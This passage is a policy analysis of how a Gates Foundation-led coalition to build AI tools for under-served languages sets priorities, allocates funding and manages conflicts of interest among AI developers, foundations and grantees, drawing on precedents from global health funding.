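The secretariat also needs care, because tracking members' commitments may mean seeing their unpublished plans. If it learned from OpenAI that an Amharic voice model was due in March and told Google, the two rivals could end up coordinating their plans through it. It can avoid this by collecting unpublished plans from each company separately and sharing only totals or facts that are already public. Having a competition lawyer at board meetings and fixing the agenda in advance are cheap precautions.

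Dividing languages among developers is the most tempting agreement and the most dangerous. With thousands of languages and few developers, it seems efficient for Google to take Hausa and Anthropic to take Amharic. A lawyer could probably defend this if the companies divide only the recording work and publish the results for everyone. But if each company agrees not to sell an assistant in the other's language, leaving Hausa speakers with one supplier, they are dividing a market. American courts treat that as illegal whatever the justification, and European law treats it almost as severely.

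## Deciding which needs come first

A voting rule settles disagreements over the proposals that reach a board. Most possible projects are excluded earlier, when someone writes the goal, chooses what to count, attaches conditions to money, invites members or funds a first round of projects. A delegate from Papua New Guinea could hold a veto on the language commitment's future board and still never see a proposal for any of her country's 800 or so languages, because a veto can only block proposals that others bring.

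### Choices that come before a vote

The language commitment aims to give people AI tools in their own language and voice, which treats language as the main obstacle. The signatories acknowledge in the Gates Foundation's text that people also need electricity, an internet connection and a cheap device, but none of their four areas of work covers these. A village in Niger without electricity might want a solar charger more than a speech model in Zarma, and the coalition has no area of work for that request. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, counts more than 6,000 languages that mainstream devices, operating systems and browsers do not support. Keyboards and fonts for those languages would help their speakers produce the text that models learn from, but a funder who reads "AI tools" will probably think of an assistant first. A coalition has to limit its scope, and sixty organisations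 cannot electrify the Sahel, but the drafters could have said whom they expected to do it.

Estimates of how many people AI leaves out depend on what the estimator counts. The language commitment gives 3.4 billion. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages* gives 4 billion, counting people whose languages and local conditions AI systems represent badly. The Gates Foundation's own Goalkeepers report estimates that 1 billion people, mostly English speakers, benefit from improving AI and 7 billion are largely left behind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to improving global AI access* (2026). An English speaker in Lagos who cannot afford a smartphone presumably belongs to the 7 billion but not to the 3.4 billion. A coalition that adopted the largest figure would spend more on phones and data bundles than this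 one, which will spend more on recordings.

Donors narrow the choice further when they earmark money, or reserve it for a particular purpose. In-kind contributions (goods, services or staff time) are earmarked by nature. Reuters reported that Anthropic's half of its $200 million agreement with the Gates Foundation consists of staff support and Claude credits over four years, while the foundation provides grants, expertise and programme design. A health ministry that joins such a programme can choose among uses for Claude, but it can't spend the credits on nurses' salaries or a competitor's speech recogniser, so it has much less choice than when it writes its own budget.

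Humanity AI, an alliance of ten foundations and no AI developers, handles earmarks more openly. Its members must make grants in at least one of five areas, which The Independent's *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence with $500 million* lists as democracy, education, artists, work and personal security. They planned to coordinate their grants at first and then pool money in a fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. The foundations chose the areas themselves, so the list is no more democratic than anyone else's, but applicants can see from it that a rural clinic does not obviously fit.

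The invitation list matters because members propose what they know. At least a dozen of the 61 names on the Gates Foundation's list are Indian. No signatory appears to be based in Indonesia or Papua New Guinea, which together have more than 1,500 languages, over a fifth of the world's total. The nearest is AI Singapore. This partly reflects who was already working on the problem, since India has a large public programme and dozens of builders. But practical obstacles can also keep groups out. Chenai Chair, who leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, told the AI Now Institute (2026) that people from small community groups miss meetings because their visas do not arrive in time or they cannot afford the flight.

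Early grants shape later ones. Microsoft says LINGUA Africa favours projects that connect open language data to real-world uses. It lists one award to a university in the United Arab Emirates for farm advice in ten African languages, including Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic and Kiswahili, and another to an Ethiopian university for primary-school materials in Awngi, a much smaller language. When the projects end, each language will have a dataset and some trained people, so a funder looking for a quick result in 2028 will find it easier to choose one of these languages than one with neither. Most second rounds probably go this way without a deliberate decision.

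### Counting people and counting languages

Xeniglossa's *Top Languages by Number of Native Speakers* reproduces an older count by Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages. In that count, 389 languages had at least a million native speakers each and together accounted for 94% of people. The figures below follow Ethnologue's 2009 edition, which has the same totals.

| Native speakers per language | Number of languages | Share of people |
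|---|---|---|
| 100 million or more | 8 | 39% |
| 10 million to 100 million | 77 | 39% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 304 | 16% |
| Under 1 million | about 6,500 | 6% |

Six per cent of today's population is about 500 million people. If all of them are among the 3.4 billion people the language commitment is meant to serve, they make up about one in seven of that group, and the signatories could reach the other 2.9 billion through the 389 larger languages alone.

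They would also have a financial reason to do so. In the 2009 figures, languages with 1 million to 10 million speakers averaged about 3 million, and smaller ones about 54,000. If a usable speech dataset costs the same for both, the cost per speaker is nearly 60 times higher for the smaller language. The World Economic Forum's *These are the world's most spoken languages* (2018) counted 114 languages with nine speakers or fewer, so recording all of them would reach at most 1,026 more people.

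Actual costs vary by language. A developer can often build on a related larger language, which makes some small languages cheaper to support, while a language without a settled spelling needs more work before anyone can transcribe it. Neither difference is likely to close a gap of sixty to one.

There is a strong case for counting speakers rather than languages. The Center for Global Development argues that reaching languages is not enough and that the goal should be to reach people with services they use. It points out that Meta claims speech recognition for 1,600 languages, but that such claims have not led to reliable service in local communities. A coalition that counted languages could add a poor model for each of a thousand and report success. Foreign donors are not the only ones who think this way. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* reports that the Masakhane hub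 aims to reach a billion Africans through 50 of the most spoken languages. Africa has more than 2,000. Google's choices look similar. UN DESA's *Mind your language* quotes Google's chief executive as saying that the company added 110 languages with half a billion speakers to Google Translate in a year, an average of 4.5 million each.

The signatories could keep the target of 3.4 billion people and also reserve a fixed share of the money, perhaps a tenth, for languages with fewer than a million speakers. That would slow progress towards the target slightly. It would also require the board to debate small languages every year, which it doesn't otherwise have to do.

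### Ranking by speakers, by need and by existing data

Even among large languages, the order of priority depends on the rule used to rank them. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the models for each of 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish models. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained only about 30% of the variation in the number of models. Nigerian Pidgin had about 85 million speakers and 10 models, while Chittagonian, in Bangladesh, had about 13 million speakers and one model. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million in Nigeria and neighbouring countries.

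If a coalition ranks these four languages by speakers, Nigerian Pidgin comes first. If it ranks them by speakers per model, Chittagonian (13 million) moves ahead of Nigerian Pidgin (8.5 million). Breton is last under both rules, yet it has received far more attention than its size would predict. Occhini and colleagues found the same for European minority languages in general, and they attribute it to European Union support. Some decisions seem to have had even less to do with need. In 2013, Microsoft released a translation system for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, when there was none for Somali or Igbo.

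A shortage of models is also a poor measure of need. Nearly every Breton speaker also speaks French, which AI systems handle well, so a Breton assistant matters more for the language's survival than for anyone's access to a doctor. For a farmer who speaks only one language, an assistant in that language could determine whether they get any advice. Ranking languages by need would require knowing how many speakers have no well-served second language, what they want to do, and how badly current tools fail them. Data on these questions is patchy. The Los Angeles Times cites the Goalkeepers report's finding that speech recognition fails less than 6% of the time in English and more than ten times as often in Yoruba. Researchers can calculate such rates only for languages that have a test, so the languages with the least data often have no score.

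Ranking languages by how much data they already have gives the quickest results, but it reproduces old decisions about which languages to work on. Occhini and colleagues found that one of the strongest predictors of how many models a language has is whether the Bible has been translated into it. The number of speakers and the size of existing text and speech collections also predicted the number of models. Bible translations are useful to developers because the same passages exist in hundreds of languages. A coalition that starts with the languages that have the most data will therefore partly follow the priorities of missionaries.

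The same researchers built an index called EQUATE that combines existing AI resources with internet access, education and other conditions, weighted according to a survey of experts. It identifies 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that have fewer than three models but seem ready for more. This is a better guide than data alone because it picks out places where a modest grant could achieve a lot. The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the index. A model's presence on Hugging Face shows that someone made an effort, but not that the model works. The index also doesn't measure whether speakers want development, only whether it is feasible.

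Some communities do not want their language recorded. Chair describes communities where younger people hoped to record their language as a link to their families, but elders refused outright. She also warns that favouring some languages could worsen political tensions, and that governments could use speech data for surveillance. A ranked list of languages cannot account for a community that wants to be left off unless the people who draw it up ask first.

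### The Gates Foundation's $1 billion

The Gates Foundation plans to spend its $1 billion for AI over two years and calls the sum a minimum. allAfrica (2026) carries the September announcement, with this approximate split:

| Area | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Education, in American classrooms and abroad | 40% | $400 million |
| Health care, from diagnosis to the discovery of drugs and vaccines | 40% | $400 million |
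| Agriculture, including advice for small farmers | 10% | $100 million |
| Digital foundations, including language datasets | 10% | $100 million |

The last row bears most directly on the language commitment. It comes to about $50 million a year, from a foundation whose annual budget is $9 billion, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The language datasets share the $50 million with whatever else counts as a digital foundation. This may still be a lot by the foundation's earlier estimate. Zameer Brey, one of its deputy directors, told Devex in February 2025 that work on African languages needed $50 million over four years, when a group of donors had just pledged $10 million.

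The announcement says the money follows "the foundation's priority areas" and names no outside body that helped set the proportions. The Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026) describes the foundation as led by Suzman under the direction of Bill Gates and its governing board, so they presumably approved the split. The split also looks much like the foundation's existing departments. The Republic reported that Suzman was narrowing the foundation's work to three goals, two in health and the third covering American education and farming in poorer countries.

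A private foundation is entitled to do this with its own money, and its staff include people who know a lot about malaria or maize. The problem arises when the coalition adopts the foundation's proportions by default. If a Senegalese ministry thought that land registration or court records mattered more than tutoring, the largest funder's money would already be allocated to other areas. Part of the education money is also for American schools, but the announcement does not include the amount. In the Gates Foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026), published five weeks after the announcement, Suzman wrote that progress starts with listening to communities and includes supporting governments as they define their own priorities. The foundation may well have consulted governments before it announced the split, but it has not published what they asked for, so outsiders cannot compare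 those requests with the split.

Suzman says in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) that he expects the $1 billion to grow. Any increase would be a good time to change the procedure. The foundation could leave the first $1 billion alone and let the recipient governments divide a published share of whatever it adds.

### "Full speed ahead"

Suzman wants the language work to continue at full speed even as AI companies call for slower development of advanced models. He told the Associated Press that even if AI "was frozen right now", which he neither expected nor was calling for, the foundation would still want to build language datasets and use them with today's tools. Gates had echoed the call for a slowdown, writing that it would leave more time to make the benefits outweigh the harm. Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for the slowdown, signed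 the language commitment.

A person can reasonably want frontier development to move slowly and existing tools to spread quickly. The slowdown the companies discuss concerns training more powerful models, and recording Hausa does not make a model more dangerous in the ways that worry them. The Korea Times' *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality, pledges $1 bil. for access* (2026) notes, though, that the foundation concentrates less on funding safeguards than on spreading what Gates sees as AI's benefits, so if the access work needs its own safeguards, someone else may have to pay for them.

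Haste also affects which needs come first. Gates wants the building blocks in place within 12 to 18 months, and the foundation says its money will support partners already doing the work. That favours languages with existing data, organisations with a grant history and countries whose officials answer quickly. A community that needs a year to decide whether it wants recording will lose its place to one that can start sooner. Chair points out that some countries have not finished their data protection laws. A coalition could let the engineering go as fast as Suzman wants but delay recording in each place until the speakers have agreed and a law or contract protects them.

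### What happened in health

People in global health have argued for two decades over whether a rich funder skews the field's priorities, and both sides have made some valid arguments.

In late 2007 Arata Kochi, head of WHO's malaria programme, complained in a memorandum to the agency's director-general that the Gates Foundation's money had drawn many leading malaria scientists into a "cartel". Its members had an interest in protecting one another's work, he wrote, so WHO could no longer easily find independent reviewers. He thought this could stifle differences of opinion and usurp WHO's role in setting policy. The New York Times published the memorandum's contents in February 2008. One of Kochi's examples was a plan to give infants preventive doses of malaria drugs at their routine vaccinations. The foundation had paid for the research, and Kochi thought its supporters were pressing WHO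 to recommend the treatment on weak evidence. The foundation replied that it encouraged outside review and did not hold scientists captive.

Kochi seems to have been too sceptical about the treatment itself. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine judged the evidence good enough in 2008, and WHO recommended the method in 2010 for areas where the drug still worked. Few governments adopted it, which suggests that it had been a higher priority for researchers than for ministries. The foundation had also paid for the committee's review, so the episode does little to answer Kochi's broader complaint that too few reviewers were independent of the funder. But malaria research had received less than $100 million a year worldwide in the early 1990s, and without the foundation fewer scientists would have worked on the disease.

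In *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health*, published in The Lancet in 2009, David McCoy and colleagues analysed 1,094 grants the foundation made between 1998 and 2007, worth $8.95 billion. Twenty organisations received 65% of the money. International bodies such as Gavi and WHO received 40%, and 82% of the rest went to recipients based in the United States. Just over a third of the total paid for research, mainly on vaccines and on microbicides to prevent HIV. An editorial in the same issue complained that the grants did not reflect the burden of disease among the poorest people.

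These figures show where the grants went more clearly than who benefited. An American charity may spend most of its grant in Kenya, and a vaccine developed in Seattle can protect a child in Chad. The figures also cannot show what recipients would have done with unrestricted money. They suggest that organisations in poorer countries rarely received the money directly and so had little chance to propose a different use for it. AI access programmes could easily repeat this pattern, since the companies and large nonprofits that are best at writing proposals are mostly in rich countries.

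The best reply to McCoy's criticism is probably the meningitis A vaccine that the Gates Foundation paid PATH, an American charity, to develop. Meningitis A epidemics used to kill thousands of people across the Sahel, and large manufacturers saw no profit in a vaccine. In 2001 the foundation gave PATH and WHO $70 million for a joint project. African health officials told the project's leaders that they could not afford more than about 50 cents a dose. The leaders made that price a requirement and found an Indian manufacturer who could meet it. Vaccination began in 2010 and has since reached more than 300 million people, and meningitis A epidemics have almost disappeared. Although a foreign donor chose the problem, the users set the condition that mattered most to them, which was the price.

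Katerini Storeng's *The GAVI Alliance and the 'Gates approach' to health system strengthening* (2014) examines influence inside a partnership with a balanced board. Gavi's board agreed in 2005 to support health systems, meaning the clinics, staff and supply chains that vaccination depends on, and set aside $500 million. One of Storeng's interviewees, a former Gavi employee, said that Bill Gates was vehemently against this spending and thought it a waste of money, and that staff took down posters about it when he visited. Storeng argues that the programme survived by becoming narrower, with support tied to immunisation and to results Gavi could count.

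The anecdote comes from one side, and Gates may have had better reasons than it suggests, since it is hard to show what a grant for "systems" achieved. Governments also held many seats, and they voted for the money against his reported wishes. But the vote did not settle the matter, because staff who expected a funder's disapproval adjusted the programme themselves. Similarly, if the language coalition's secretariat knows that the Gates Foundation prefers health uses, it may stop forwarding proposals for courtroom interpretation before anyone at the foundation has seen one.

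The dispute over pneumococcal vaccines was about what a scheme should pay for. Pneumococcus causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing several hundred thousand young children a year. Five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for an advance market commitment, with $50 million of it coming from the foundation. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product at a set price if a company makes it. Companies agreed to sell doses to Gavi for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return, they received a share of the fund as a top-up on their early doses. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the target of 200 million, could earn 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

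In 2006 an expert committee compared six diseases and recommended pneumococcus as the trial case, largely because vaccines for it were nearly ready. The scheme could therefore show results within a few years, which would not have been possible with a malaria vaccine. Donald Light, a sociologist who had earlier left a working group on the idea, objected that the money was meant to get companies to invent something. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and the two companies that stood to gain most, GSK and Pfizer, already had improved versions in late development. He thought donors were paying extra for vaccines they could have bought for less by bargaining. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, later campaigned for a price of $5 per child for all three doses, about half of what Gavi was paying. In 2016 it refused a donation of about a million doses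 from Pfizer because it wanted a lasting price cut instead.

In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder defend the scheme, crediting it with more than 150 million immunised children and an estimated 700,000 lives saved. They also found that coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the rest of the world about five years faster than it did for the rotavirus vaccine. Kremer had helped develop the idea, and a comparison with one other vaccine is weak evidence of what the $1.5 billion added. But Light's cheaper bargain was hypothetical, and children in poor countries had already waited nearly a decade for a vaccine that American children received in 2000. The scheme was probably worth having but probably too generous, and the donors could have better judged whether they were overpaying if the companies had disclosed their costs.

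The argument matters for languages because the Center for Global Development cites the pneumococcal scheme as a model. Its blog post proposes a market that pays people for local data according to how many users the data help to serve, though the post describes the design as incomplete. Payment by use would move the choice from donors to users, and the largest languages have the most users. Light's objection would apply to those languages too, since developers will probably collect Kiswahili data anyway as the market grows. A sensible version would pay a higher rate per user where nobody else is recording, and nothing where a company would have paid for the data anyway.

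In all four cases, the same defence of the funders is that they paid for needs nobody else was paying for. This is often true, and more so now than it was then. Suzman told Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *How the Gates Foundation's CEO plans to shape its last 20 years*, that the foundation's influence had never been greater, but for the wrong reason, because governments had cut their aid. The defence justifies the spending better than it justifies how the funders chose what to pay for. A funder can still ask the people most harmed by neglect which part of the problem to start with, as the meningitis project did about price.

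### Moving the choice away from donors

The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) has worked out a practical way to decide which needs come first. Médecins Sans Frontières and several public research institutes, including ones in Brazil, India, Kenya and Malaysia, founded it in 2003 to develop treatments that drug companies had no commercial reason to pursue. Before DNDi starts on a drug, it writes a target product profile, a list of the properties the finished treatment must have. Doctors, patients' representatives and national disease programmes from the affected countries help to write it.

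Sleeping sickness shows why this is useful. One of the old treatments contained arsenic and killed about one patient in twenty, and its main replacement required hospital infusions. In its profile, DNDi specified an oral treatment that worked in both stages of the disease, was safe without close monitoring and survived tropical heat. A chemist working alone might have aimed for a higher cure rate and accepted the infusions. DNDi and the drug company Sanofi developed fexinidazole, a ten-day course of tablets, which the European regulator endorsed in 2018. DNDi's donors include the Gates Foundation, but its policy is to accept no more than a quarter of its funds from any single donor and to minimize earmarked gifts.

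A language coalition could write a profile of requirements for each tool before asking developers for anything. The profile for a maternal health line in Chittagonian might require the system to understand an elderly woman on a bad telephone connection, handle Bengali medical terms mixed into callers' speech, recognise a short list of danger signs, run on a basic phone and cost the ministry no more than a stated amount per call. Midwives in Chittagong could write most of that in an afternoon. Developers could then say which requirements they can meet, and planning would start from those needs rather than from how to use the credits.

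A product profile specifies what a tool should do, but not whether Chittagonian should come before Hausa. Health researchers have used scoring to set priorities of this kind. Igor Rudan and colleagues developed one such method in the 2000s for the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative. Experts propose research questions and score each one against criteria such as whether research can answer it, whether the result would reach patients, how much disease it would prevent and whether it would help the poorest. A wider group, which can include parents and health workers, may give the criteria different weights.

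The example below uses invented scores out of 100 for three languages, including the nearly extinct Tjwao. "Gap" is how badly current tools serve a language's speakers, and "urgency" is how soon it will be too late to record the language.

| Language | People reached | Gap | Feasibility | Urgency | Equal weights | Gap counts double | Urgency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 90 | 40 | 90 | 10 | **58** | 54 | 48 |
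| Chittagonian | 60 | 90 | 50 | 20 | 55 | **62** | 48 |
| Tjwao | 5 | 90 | 20 | 100 | 54 | 61 | **63** |

Each language wins under one set of weights, so whoever sets the weights decides the result, and a board that has already seen the scores can pick weights that make its favourite win. The remedy is to fix the weights before anyone scores, have people other than the coalition's funders set them, and publish every score. Publishing does not fix another weakness, which is that the organisers choose the scorers. Experts who know Hausa well may mark it as feasible because they know how they would do it. Even so, a losing community can use the published table to see which score lost it the funding and dispute that score, which it cannot do with a foundation's internal decision.

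PULSE, the American public health programme run by the Coalition for Health AI (2026), takes a simpler approach by separating the donors from the choice of recipients. OpenAI and Anthropic gave ten enterprise licences, with up to 2,000 seats for public health staff. A 17-person cross-sector leadership council chooses the ten health departments that receive them, aiming for a mix of regions, political contexts and sizes. A tribal health authority can apply alongside a big city. Because the council chooses, a company cannot simply hand licences to the agencies most likely to become large customers. The council's independence depends on its membership, but the announcement does not name the members or say whether the donors are represented on it.

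The council's choice is also limited because the organisers fixed five uses before applications opened: predicting waves of drug use, mapping the social causes of ill health, analysing community feedback, translating public messages and retrieving clinical data. Staff in the chosen departments can state a preference among the five. A county whose main problem is a backlog of restaurant inspections, or too few nurses, can apply only for help with something else. Applicants had about three weeks, from 16 July to 7 August 2026, which suits departments that already employ a grant writer.

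Fixing the uses helps here because ten departments working on the same few tasks can compare results, and the programme intends to write guidance for the rest of the country. The organisers could have kept that advantage and still asked health departments in June which five tasks they most wanted help with. The council could ask them before a second round, when it will also know which of the first five the departments used.

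## Finding and handling conflicts of interest

Publishing the scores for each language lets a losing community dispute them, but the scores don't show which scorers had a reason to favour another language. If the person who rates Hausa works for a company that plans to launch a Hausa assistant next year, she has a conflict of interest, even if she knows the subject better than anyone else and gives the same score as someone with no stake would. A conflict of interest exists when a person or body with a duty to a shared goal also has an interest that could bias its judgement.

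### Having a conflict and acting on it

Anyone can check whether the scorer has a conflict of interest by asking who employs her. It is much harder to find out whether she acted on it, and she may not know herself. WHO makes this distinction in its Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, the rules its member states adopted in 2016 for dealing with companies, foundations, charities and universities. Under the framework, a conflict of interest is a risk of improper action and does not mean that any has occurred.

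Having an interest in a decision is not evidence of misconduct. Nobody has shown that any signatory of the language commitment influenced a decision for its own benefit, and the coalition has barely begun to make decisions. This is a good time to compile a register of interests, because no entry could be read as an accusation about a past vote.

A register of interests needs separate entries for people and institutions. A person's conflict can end when she sells her shares or changes jobs, and she can leave the room during a vote. But if Google's delegate steps out of a vote on a contract for Google and her deputy votes in her place, Google's conflict remains. An institution can also have a conflict that none of its staff has, as when a foundation's endowment depends on one company whose shares its programme officers don't own. WHO asks individual experts to declare their interests over the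 past four years, and it checks organisations separately by looking at who funds and governs them.

The joint text on the Gates Foundation's website has no clause on conflicts of interest, but a secretariat could compile most of a register of interests from public documents.

### The AI developers

The developers could gain training data, users and goodwill. The open licence reduces the advantage from data, since a Hausa dataset that anyone may use gives Google no lead over Mistral. A developer can still gain by influencing what the coalition records. A company that hopes to sell customer-service agents to Nigerian banks would want recordings of people discussing their account balances, while a midwife would prefer recordings of women describing pain. A developer that runs the donated tools may also see people's conversations with them, which the open licence on the recordings doesn't cover.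 A clinic that gets used to a donated model may pay to keep it when the credits run out.

Public goodwill is more valuable than usual to Anthropic and OpenAI while they prepare to sell shares to the public. According to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund in October 2026, subject to its stockholders' approval. The fund would be part of the company, and Anthropic had not yet decided who would choose the beneficiaries. If the fund ever paid for language work, it would need its own entry in the register.

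Some of the technology companies also own stakes in others, which a list of signatories would not show. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI's operating company in October 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon then agreed to invest $50 billion, most of it conditional, and Nvidia $30 billion. Amazon and Google are large shareholders in Anthropic. If Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the OpenAI Foundation each had a seat on the coalition's board, four members would gain when OpenAI did well. The board would need to know this before relying on rivals to police one another.

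Smaller members have interests too. AP's *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* quotes E.M. Lewis-Jong, chief executive of Mozilla Data Collective, who called training on data scraped from the internet the "original sin" of many AI tools. Her organisation runs a platform where communities share recordings on their own terms. She may well be right, but her platform would also benefit if the coalition required everyone to work that way. Karya, which pays people in India to record speech, would presumably bid for recording contracts.

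### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is almost entirely a stake in one developer. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, the company that builds the models, when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A tax filing valued the foundation's equity at $140.2 billion and its rights to shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, about $167 billion in total. That made it the largest American charity by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times.

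OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* put the stake at over $180 billion after the company's 2026 funding round. That is a little more than 21% of the round's $852 billion closing valuation, so the new investment has probably diluted the original 26%.

The foundation has only recently begun to give on a large scale. It granted $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025. In March 2026 its chair, Taylor, pledged at least $1 billion over the following year for life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes, but not for languages (*Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, 2026). Some of that money counts towards an earlier $25 billion commitment with no time frame (Beaty, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, 2026). By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the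 Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026).

A billion dollars is about 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets at the end of 2025. An American private foundation generally has to spend about 5% of its assets each year, which would be over $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it is not legally a private foundation. It also could not easily raise that much, because its wealth is mostly shares in a company that is not yet publicly traded.

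OpenAI openly explains in *Built to benefit everyone* that the better the company does, the more its nonprofit foundation's stake is worth and the more the foundation can spend on philanthropy. If the coalition persuaded the Ethiopian government to build its health line on a rival's model, the foundation would lose a little of its future grant money. Its staff could sincerely believe that a sale for OpenAI also helps medical research, which makes this conflict harder to notice than ordinary greed.

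OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation share people as well as money. At the reorganisation, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI promised that one of the seven would leave the company's board within a year. Anna Makanju, who heads the foundation's work with civil society and philanthropies, was previously the company's vice-president of global impact. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of critics, asks in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* whether the foundation is "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

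That may be unfair. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. No other signatory has that power over a frontier developer, and the foundation could use it to get Luganda tested. But WHO's framework requires a philanthropic foundation to be clearly independent of any company in its governance, and WHO can treat a nonprofit as a business if a business has too much influence over it. The OpenAI Foundation would have trouble meeting that standard, although the drafters probably weren't thinking of a charity that controls a company. The sensible entry for the language commitment would treat the foundation as a developer whenever a decision affects developers, whatever seat it holds.

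### The Gates Foundation

Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft, which signed the language commitment. Until recently the Gates Foundation also held shares in the company through its trust, the separate body that manages its endowment. The trust reduced its holding every quarter from late 2023, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Bill Gates's Full Microsoft Exit Shouldn't Have Come as a Surprise*, and sold the last 7.7 million shares in the first quarter of 2026. MT Newswires' *Gates Foundation Sells Remaining Stake in Microsoft* (2026) puts their value at $3.71 billion at the end of 2025. *Bill Gates Depot*, an article on a German investors' site, reports that the trust still held none in the third quarter.

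The Gates Foundation trust's largest remaining holdings are in Berkshire Hathaway, a Canadian railway, a maker of diggers and a rubbish collector. Financial Express' *Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation trust portfolio* names no AI developer among the trust's second-quarter holdings. The filing behind these figures covers only shares traded in the United States, so it would not show a stake in a private company.

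Gates himself still owned about 103 million Microsoft shares in May 2026, worth $43 billion, according to Oninvest's *Bill Gates Foundation sold its entire stake in Microsoft*. That is about 1.4% of the company, and it gives him a small indirect interest in OpenAI through Microsoft's stake. He has promised to give nearly all his wealth away through the foundation by 2045, so those shares are also future grant money. The register should therefore show no Microsoft holding for the foundation and a large one for its chair, who speaks for the coalition in public. Hausa recordings seem unlikely to affect Microsoft's share price, though, so this interest probably has little practical effect.

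The foundation's partnerships with developers matter more. It has the $200 million agreement with Anthropic and the Horizon 1000 programme with OpenAI, and in September 2026 it announced a programme with Google for 200 million farmers. Dastin reported for Reuters that language is one focus of the Anthropic agreement. As convenor, the foundation may therefore have to judge in public whether Anthropic has done enough for African languages while running a joint project with Anthropic on the same subject, and a poor verdict would reflect on its choice of partner.

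### Grantees and people with two roles

Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, signed the commitment as an independent member. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a 40-month grant of $4,998,785, starting in September 2025, to develop language models and tools for a billion people who mainly speak African languages. The grant comes to roughly $1.5 million a year and runs until about the end of 2028. The signatories will be working out their governance during that time, so Masakhane will be partly funded by the foundation when it argues about how much power the foundation should have.

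Masakhane has received Gates Foundation grants, but that need not keep it quiet. Masakhane's Chenai Chair has spoken publicly about elders who refused to be recorded, which was awkward for a coalition trying to move quickly. Several other signatories, including Unicef and the Clinton Health Access Initiative, have also received Gates grants. The foundation publishes its grants, so a secretariat could add them to the register in an afternoon. The register would then show how many of the members speaking for poorer countries have the same funder.

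Neil Buddy Shah has a personal conflict of interest that doesn't depend on shares, because he is chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which advises health ministries, and still chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Skoll Foundation's *Neil Buddy Shah* lists both posts, and Anthropic named him as the trust's chair when it announced in 2026 that Ben Bernanke was joining. The trust is meant to hold Anthropic to its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic says that directors the trust appointed now make up a majority of its board.

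Trustees own no equity in Anthropic, take no share of its profits and are paid only for their time, so Shah gains no money if a ministry buys Claude. But he has duties to two organisations. If the Malawian health ministry asked the Clinton Health Access Initiative to recommend an AI assistant, Shah would be both the initiative's chief executive and a trustee overseeing the maker of one of the candidates. Because he chairs a body meant to restrain Anthropic, he might judge Claude more harshly than most people would. A colleague could easily handle such a recommendation instead.

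A register also needs a time limit on past jobs. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a director of the OpenAI Foundation, ran the Gates Foundation until 2020. Under WHO's four-year rule she would not have to declare that job, which seems about right. If old jobs counted indefinitely, many people in global health would have long lists of entries that few would read.

### What disclosure achieves

Publishing the register is the mildest and least burdensome remedy, requiring some staff time and causing a little embarrassment. But disclosure can backfire if the coalition relies on it alone.

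In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance, while student advisers could examine the jars up close and suggest a figure. The experimenters paid the estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers when the estimator was accurate and others when the estimator guessed high, and they told only some estimators about the second arrangement.

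Advisers who earned more from accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Their estimates were worse than those of estimators who didn't know, and their advisers earned more. Some advisers seem to have felt free to exaggerate once the estimators had been warned, and some probably exaggerated because they expected their advice to be discounted.

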